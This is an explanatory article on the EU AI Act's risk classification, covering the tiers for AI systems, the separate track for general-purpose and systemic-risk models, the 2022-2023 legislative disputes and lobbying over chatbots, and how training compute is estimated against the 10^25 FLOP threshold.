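# Risk tiers for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and risk assessment before release

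## How the AI Act sorts AI by risk

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages until August 2028. It binds companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. It sorts AI into legal classes, each with its own duties. These classes are risk tiers, although the Act's own term is "classification".

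The Act contains two sorting schemes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 with risk classes for AI systems only. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind a chatbot. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the finished law as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after the proposal and before the final text, doesn't fit neatly into either scheme because it has no single use and runs on very capable models.

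### Four classes of AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system's class depends mainly on its intended purpose. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act's opening articles as amended, defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider's own descriptions of the system therefore largely determine its class.

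Prohibited practices form the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine of them, including the use of software that reads employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added this ban, prohibits providers from marketing systems intended to generate such material. It also prohibits them from marketing systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The ban can therefore apply to a general image generator that was not built to produce this material.

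High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing product law, such as AI-based medical software. The second is by being intended by its provider for a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Sorting CVs for a recruiter is one of these uses. The European Commission stresses in its answers to common questions that a system must match a specific use listed under an area, not just operate in that area. Even then, the provider can avoid the high-risk classification by documenting, before release, that the system meets the Act's conditions for posing no significant risk.

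Other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must make the output detectable as artificial.

The European Commission describes all other uses of AI as "minimal to no risk", and gives the example of unlocking a smartphone with one's face. Much the same technique is high-risk when used to pick a person out of a crowd, and police may not use it that way live in public places, apart from narrow exceptions. The Commission has put the share of unregulated systems at 85%, but that estimate dates from the drafting of the proposal, before ChatGPT existed, and is a poor guide to today's market. Even these systems are not entirely unregulated, since the Act calls on all providers and deployers of AI systems to support their staff's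 understanding of AI.

The four classes can overlap, although the Commission's pyramid diagram makes them look mutually exclusive. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them would be high-risk and would also have to disclose that it is a machine.

### The separate track for models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The legal definition contains no number, so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This computation threshold is roughly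 what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. There can be exceptions, since a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify and a smaller one may be general enough.

This track has two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers their models could create. A model belongs to this upper level if it is capable enough, which the Act presumes from the amount of computation used in training, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with equivalent impact. Its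 examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

A model's intended purpose has almost no effect on whether it counts as general-purpose. A model that a company recommended only for writing poetry would still be general-purpose if it could also write software and explain tax law.

### ChatGPT and the model beneath it

GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and its other models, with a website, an app and tools. Under *Recital 97* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, "such as for example a user interface". A system that can serve a variety of purposes because it contains a general-purpose model is called a general-purpose AI system in *Recital 100* (European Commission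 website).

The distinction matters because the duties may fall on different companies. Suppose a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on GPT-5 and sells it to a bank. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is the deployer. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe at home.

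OpenAI is the provider of both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so ChatGPT can fall under both tracks. According to Recital 97, when a company puts its own model into its own product and releases the product, the model counts as released too, and the duties for models apply "in addition to those for AI systems".

The Act has no separate risk class for general-purpose AI systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the chapter on models contains no rules for these systems. They are classified in the same way as any other AI system. ChatGPT is clearly subject to transparency duties. Whether it is also high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to define for a product sold on its ability to do nearly anything. The Commission states in its answers to common questions that general-purpose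 systems "may be used as high-risk AI systems in their own right". This leaves their classification largely unsettled, because it depends on what the provider intends, and users can do many things the provider never mentioned.

The Act also has separate rules for models and systems without drawing a clear line between them. It defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of regulations and technical standards, found the same gap well beyond the EU. It found many definitions of systems but few of models, and those few were often derived from the definitions of systems. It is not obvious, for instance, whether a filter that screens a chatbot's answers is part of the model or part of the product around it. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, have no category of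 their own. The Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so both sets of rules can apply.

Both tracks depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model or system available in the EU in the course of business. Free services and open-source releases count. A model that a company uses only internally can also count if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if its use affects people's rights. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model or system is placed on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. But a high-risk system must already meet its requirements when it is placed on the market, so the provider has to do the assessment beforehand.

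### When the rules apply

The dates below combine the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with its guidance on older models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency rules for systems |
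| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of artificial content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For the first year, the duties for general-purpose models were binding, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The extra time for older models may also cover some newer releases, because the Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as a single model. A model released under a new name in late 2026 could still have until August 2027 to comply if it came from an older model's pre-training run, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether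 it did.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply has to follow them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If ChatGPT turned out to be high-risk, it would probably not stay exempt for long, because OpenAI often replaces the models inside it.

### Why the high-risk rules came late

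The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rules for regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. European Parliament Research dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the text in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the June date for the Council. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

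The official reasons for the delay, given in Recital 40 of the signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are that technical standards were late and national authorities were appointed late. The recital also states that keeping the original date would significantly increase costs. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the high-risk requirements into detailed specifications. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list.

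Compliance was still possible without the standards, because they are voluntary. A company that follows them is legally presumed to have met the requirements. Without them, a provider would have had to decide for itself what adequate human oversight means, for example, and hope that the authority agreed. Whether that justified a delay of more than a year is partly a political judgement, and the political climate favoured delay. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council's announcement as carried by the EU's diplomatic service, places the regulation in a wider campaign to cut administrative burdens on business, and the minister speaking for the Council presented it as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

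The Commission originally proposed that the rules begin some time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates this proposal to 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and fixed the start at those latest dates. Companies can now plan for fixed dates, but the rules will start then even if the remaining standards are late again.

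The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, although no harmonised standards exist for them either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. Instead, the Commission points providers to the voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, which explains how they can meet their duties. Signing the code does not give providers the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

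## The 2023 attempt to class text-generating AI as high-risk

The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, classified systems by their providers' intended use and included no rule for systems without a particular use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that OpenAI had already released such a system, the language model GPT-3, in June 2020. They trace the gap to a Commission White Paper of February 2020, which had chosen sector and intended use as the test for high risk. The drafters kept that test although the technology had changed. According to The Japan Times (2023), the word "chatbot" appeared once in the 108-page proposal.

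The test was also easy to get around. Wang argued in *AI-assisted consumer* that the developer of a general system could declare a purpose outside the high-risk list. If another company gave the system a sensitive purpose, that company would become the provider and take over the duties. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to screen job applicants would have taken on all of these duties, even though it did not have the model itself and knew little about how OpenAI had built it.

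Over the next two years, lawmakers tried two fixes, both within the high-risk class. The Council would have classed general-purpose systems by whether they could be used in a high-risk way, and Parliament's lead negotiators by the kind of text they produced.

### The Council's test of possible use

The Council began work on general-purpose AI systems well before ChatGPT, contrary to Boine and Rolnick's claim that policymakers decided to add provisions on them after its release. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, credits the first article on these systems to Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. In May 2022 the French presidency circulated a definition that included open-source software, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements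 for general purpose systems* reported. The Czech presidency finished the text, and the member states' ambassadors agreed on it unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December.

Article 4b of the adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as components of them to meet the high-risk requirements. For these systems, any mention of intended purpose was to mean possible use. A chatbot can rank job applicants whatever its provider recommends, so this wording would have placed almost every capable chatbot under the high-risk requirements.

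The Council softened the rule in several ways. The requirements would have applied only through an implementing act, a detailed follow-up regulation over which member states have a say. The Commission would have had to adopt this act within 18 months of the law's entry into force, adapting the requirements to what was technically feasible and to the way companies build on one another's systems. Providers would have checked their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Article 4c would also have let a provider leave the regime.

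Critics disliked the delay for different reasons. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objected in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that such a central question should be settled in the law itself. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) worried that the words "may be used" could mean that the duties began only once somebody used the system in a high-risk area. By then, biased or unlawfully collected training data would already have spread into many products. The Council's text gives that reading little support, because it equates purpose with possible use, but nobody could be sure until the Commission wrote the implementing act.

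### The opt-out problem

Under Article 4c, the rules did not apply when the provider had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. A paragraph in the terms of use could therefore have exempted a chatbot, even though it could still rank job applicants and recruiters would be just as likely to ask it to. Helberger and Diakopoulos concluded that providers' incentives to think about safety from the start were "potentially close to zero".

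Their account leaves out a limit in the same article. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Providers also had to act against misuse that they detected or heard about. The limit is hard to apply to a mass product because the Council did not define how much suspicion was "sufficient". Any company with millions of users knows that some of them will ignore the terms, so a literal reading would cancel the exemption for every popular chatbot. Under a loose reading, hardly any provider would lose it.

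OpenAI had pointed out another flaw in September 2022, when it commented on an earlier draft with nearly the same clause. In its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, OpenAI wrote that it expected to qualify for the exemption because it already refused uses such as deciding who was eligible for a job. But it objected that a provider that studied misuse would lose the exemption because of what it learned, while a provider that did not study it would keep the exemption. OpenAI proposed exempting any provider that banned high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

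OpenAI was right about the incentive, but its remedy is less convincing. A provider could have avoided the high-risk requirements by doing lighter risk management to its own standard, and the proposed wording made nobody responsible for checking.

Bitkom wanted a broader exemption. Under its edits, a provider would have had to exclude only "reasonably foreseeable" high-risk uses. It would have lost the exemption if it promoted the system for such uses, but no longer if it simply had reason to expect misuse. A provider that knew recruiters were ranking applicants with its chatbot would have stayed exempt, provided it took proportionate steps against them.

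The final Act has no Article 4c, but it still defines a system's purpose by the provider's own documents. The dispute resumed with the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines.

### Text generators in Annex III

Parliament's attempt began before ChatGPT's release, though it is often remembered as a panicked reaction to it. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were the Act's co-rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position. They included text generators in their draft report of 20 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

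Their Amendment 297 added a new heading, "Other applications", to Annex III. Its first entry covered AI systems intended to generate complex text, such as news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles, from "limited human input", if that text "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". A second entry covered deepfakes of real people. The rapporteurs justified both entries by citing the systems' "potential for deception", and called the text generators "AI authors". They added that classing a system as high-risk did not mean it was undesirable.

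The first version had no exceptions. Both rapporteurs soon proposed some, each in a separate amendment with colleagues. Parltrack, a database of Parliament's work, dates Tudorache's committee amendments to 13 June 2022. The entry returned in a compromise version of Annex III that the rapporteurs circulated on 6 February 2023, according to PYMNTS (2023), summarising the Brussels news outlet Euractiv. This version caused the public row.

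| Date | Version | What it left out of the high-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Amendment 297, by both rapporteurs | Nothing |
| June 2022 | Amendment 3237, by Tudorache and colleagues | Systems used only for text that a human reviews and for which somebody established in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility |
| June 2022 | Amendment 3238, by Benifei and colleagues | Text in evidently artistic, creative or fictional work |
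| February 2023 | Compromise draft, in Euractiv's paraphrase | Text that undergoes human review and for which a person or organisation is legally liable |
| April 2023 | Parliament's negotiating draft | The whole entry, which the rapporteurs had deleted |

Whether the entry would have covered ChatGPT is less clear than either side claimed. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the EU was about to class ChatGPT as high-risk, along with the writing aid Grammarly and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a reply by the commentator Tiulkanov, called these tools "obviously out of scope". Tiulkanov argued that chatbot users know a machine is writing, so the text can't falsely appear human to them, and that they review it before using it. OpenAI, however, had feared that under the original wording GPT-3 and its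 image generator DALL-E would count as inherently high-risk because they were "theoretically capable" of producing such content.

OpenAI overlooks the word "intended", since a system can be capable of a use without being meant for it. Still, drafting articles and scripts is such an ordinary use of a chatbot that a provider would have struggled to call it unintended. Tiulkanov's reading works only if the person who might be deceived is the chatbot's user, but news stories and scientific papers have other readers, who never see the chat window. The exception in Amendment 3237 would not have helped much either, because it covered only systems used "exclusively" for reviewed text with an answerable publisher in the EU. A newspaper could promise that for its in-house writing tool, but OpenAI could hardly promise it for everyone who uses ChatGPT. If the February draft kept the word "exclusively",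 ChatGPT was probably in the high-risk class.

Tiulkanov's other objection is stronger. The other areas in Annex III are fields where AI can do serious harm, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and the Commission could add new uses only within those areas. A heading called "Other applications" would have removed that limit and let the Commission extend the list to nearly anything without going back to Parliament and the Council. The entry also fit poorly with the rest of the list because it classed systems by what their output looked like, so a system that wrote a novel would have needed the same paperwork as one that marks exams.

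On 26 April, Table.Media's *AI Act: ChatGPT not a high-risk system* (2023) reported, based on sources in the negotiations, that the rapporteurs had deleted the entry and that Parliament's draft no longer classed general-purpose systems as high-risk as such.

### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI had asked for this deletion. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents obtained through freedom of information requests to reconstruct the company's contacts with the Commission. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were concerned that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. The White Paper went to Commission and Council officials that September.

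OpenAI mainly argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although others could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. For text generators, it recommended relying on the Act's transparency article instead of Annex III. It also wanted narrower entries on employment and education, so that software for drafting job advertisements or exam questions would not count as software for choosing applicants or assessing students. Finally, it asked that safety updates not trigger a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements.

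"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The result did match OpenAI's requests, but it is harder to show that the requests caused it. Five months after the White Paper, the text-generator entry was still in the rapporteurs' draft, and the Council had kept the misuse clause that OpenAI wanted removed. Many others also made similar requests. *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), a statement from the software industry lobby BSA and nine other associations, urged lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, and the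 US government was making a similar case.

OpenAI's case relied heavily on its own safeguards. It offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. This allowed OpenAI to review who signed up and cut off abusers. Leufer summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". Two months later OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public, and by early 2023 it had about 100 million users. Nobody could vet what each of them meant to do with it, which weakened this part of OpenAI's case before Parliament took its decision.

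### Who should carry the duties

In a paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government warned that risk-management duties would be very burdensome for general-purpose providers and "in some cases impossible" to meet, since they may see little of how customers use their systems.

More than fifty experts and organisations made nearly the opposite argument in a policy brief in April 2023. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla among the affiliations of the brief's main contributors. The signatories argued that the development of general-purpose AI creates risks that companies further down the chain cannot effectively fix. Mehtab Khan, one of them, gave the example of a model that imitates musicians.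 A regulator judging whether it infringes their rights has to look at how the developer collected the data and under what licences, which a firm that only builds an app on the model may not know. The signatories therefore opposed any exemption for general-purpose AI, and any rule that would let developers avoid responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer", as Article 4c might have done.

Both arguments are largely right, because the developer knows the data and the design, and the customer knows the use. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) had already concluded from this that the two should share the duties. The brief makes a good case for giving developers duties of their own, but a weaker case that the high-risk requirements are the right ones, because the Commission wrote them for systems with a known use. The maker of a hiring tool can test it for bias against applicants,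 but the maker of a general model would have to run equivalent tests for every use its customers might think of.

Industry's simplest argument was that most uses are harmless. DOT Europe, which represents large internet companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, wrote in spring 2023 that "not all GPAI [general-purpose AI] is high risk" and that classing it all as high-risk would be disproportionate. It quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition and digital policy, as saying "we don't regulate AI technologies, we regulate the uses of AI". Most uses surely are harmless, but when a hundred million people use a chatbot, even a small share of harmful requests can do a lot of harm, and the same chatbot that writes birthday poems can also judge CVs. DOT Europe also conceded that generative AI "may come with a higher risk" than other general-purpose AI. Its argument is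 therefore much stronger against classing every general-purpose system as high-risk than against special duties for chatbots.

Helberger and Diakopoulos thought that the high-risk class would not work for generative AI. Duties that began only with a high-risk use would come too late, while classing every generative system as high-risk because somebody might use it that way would create a serious danger of over-regulation. They proposed a "general-risk category" for general-purpose AI, with duties suited to two unusual features, its lack of a fixed context and the enormous scale on which it spreads.

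They gave some idea of what those duties might be:

- Data rules would ask whether a developer had taken people's work for training without their knowledge, permission or payment, as well as whether the data were accurate and unbiased.
- Providers of very large generative models would regularly look for systemic risks and reduce them, much as the Digital Services Act already required of the largest online platforms.
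- Regulators would examine the contract terms between providers and users. OpenAI was already writing its own list of riskier uses, including healthcare, coaching and news, and setting extra conditions for them.

Helberger and Diakopoulos did not define "very large" or specify how heavy the duties should be for everyone else. But their proposal avoided a problem in both the Council's and the rapporteurs' versions, which could impose duties on the maker of a product with many uses only by classing the product as high-risk. The final law is closer to Helberger and Diakopoulos's proposal than to either draft.

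### From foundation models to a two-level track

Parliament replaced the text-generator entry with a set of duties for "foundation models". The definition, as quoted by JD Supra, covered AI models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

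Providers of foundation models would have had to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to meet design, information and environmental requirements. The law firm Linklaters noted that providers would have to do the risk work and register the model in an EU database before releasing it in the EU. For generative models such as GPT, the European Parliament's *AI Act: a step closer to the first rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced further duties, including disclosing that AI had generated the content. Parliament had thus shifted the pre-release assessment from a model's use to the model itself. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category.

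In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the plan had no sanctions at first. Developers would have had to publish model cards, short documents describing their models. According to The Paypers, the three governments argued that the risk lay in applications of AI and that the Act regulated those applications, not the technology.

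This was the Commission's reasoning in 2021, and it had the same weakness. A customer can learn from a model card that the training data is flawed, but usually can't repair it. It is also unclear what "mandatory" would have meant without a penalty.

Spain, which by then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed a compromise in a note before the final talks. General-purpose models would have separate rules under a new AI Office, while national authorities would go on supervising AI systems. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiations. The two sides settled the issue on 8 December 2023, at the end of a 36-hour session.

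The deal created the final Act's two levels of duties, with basic ones for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for systemic-risk models, which are identified partly by training compute. It dropped the term "foundation model". Parliament kept binding duties on the models themselves, though most developers got lighter duties than it had planned. The three governments had called for codes, and the law lets developers use them to meet the duties but not to replace them.

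The final Act placed text generators under its transparency rules, as OpenAI had wanted. Under Article 50, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception reuses the condition from Amendment 3237 for a new purpose.

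The law was signed in June 2024, according to Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024). The signed law contains nothing like the Council's Article 4b, so general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT again fall under the intended-purpose test of 2021.

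## The training-compute line for systemic-risk models

The December 2023 deal classified the general-purpose models behind chatbots separately, with almost no regard to their intended purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Only a handful of models had used that much compute when the negotiators chose the threshold. Three years later, the largest known training run has used almost a hundred times that amount, and some models below the threshold perform nearly as well as the best ones.

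### How a model enters the class

A model must first count as general-purpose, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show how the Commission arrived at 10^23 FLOP of training compute as its rule of thumb for this. The Commission looked at eight models, most with between one and three billion parameters. One with 3.8 billion parameters took slightly less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Another with only 600 million took slightly more, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Training compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data, so the Commission prefers it to a count of parameters.

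The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to establish this, but the Commission had not specified any when it issued the guidelines. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

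The Commission expects the "most advanced" standard behind the presumption to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a proxy for uncertainty about general-purpose models. That describes the systemic-risk category well, although the compute threshold is concrete.

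When the Commission instead places a model in the class by decision, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, it has to take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indications of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable it is and which tools it can use
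- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria are unrelated to how capable a model is. A mediocre model in a very popular chatbot could in principle be classed as a systemic-risk model because so many people and companies depend on it.

The Commission can take such a decision on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It has had this power since 2 August 2025, but it did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months.

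### Notification and challenge

A provider has to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model crosses the 10^25 FLOP line or it becomes known that the model will. Companies usually know in advance because they reserve computing capacity well before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the line. A company with a lower estimate has to keep counting, because any later training of the same model adds to the total. In the notification, the company gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure.

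In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data.

The Commission treats safeguards, such as training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, as ways of reducing risk, not as evidence that the model falls outside the systemic-risk class. A provider that challenges its model's classification must still meet the duties that come with it while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the challenge, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

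A provider whose model is slightly above the line should by now find it fairly easy to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known model. But the provider has to make this argument when it notifies the Commission. The guidelines describe no later review for a model that was at the frontier at the time of notification and has since fallen behind. Only the provider of a model that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment, and it must give new reasons and wait at least six months after the decision.

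If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. It first has to find out about the model, which is easier for a famous chatbot than for a model offered only to businesses.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began to apply, no such list appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

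### Companies that modify somebody else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission treats it as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold of more than a third of the original model's training compute.

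If the original model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company could use up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming the provider of the modified model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit must notify the Commission and takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, because the modified model is also presumed to be one.

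These are very large amounts of compute for a modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach them, but defends the rule as forward-looking. The rule makes sense for capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to change. It works less well for safeguards, because a developer can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute, and the original provider may have based its risk assessment on those refusals. The Commission could still treat such a developer as a provider under the wording about significant changes in systemic risk, but a developer relying on the one-third guide would not expect this.

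The rule applies only to other companies, since further training by the original provider counts towards the same model's total.

### Estimating the compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model's prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

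A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is more than three times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is on the other side. It learned from almost the same amount of text, 14.8 trillion tokens, but uses only 37 billion parameters for each token:

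6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but it consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Putting the total into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 far above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines make this mistake a little more likely because they define P as the total number of parameters. They give the formula for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, but no version for models like DeepSeek-V3.

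Providers can use another method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The main alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP. The margin matters near the line, because a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used slightly more than 10^25.

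The formula also covers only part of what the law counts. Recital 111 of the Act includes the computation used for every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or research that only helped its engineers find a better method. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's estimates count only pretraining and fine-tuning, so the legal total can be higher.

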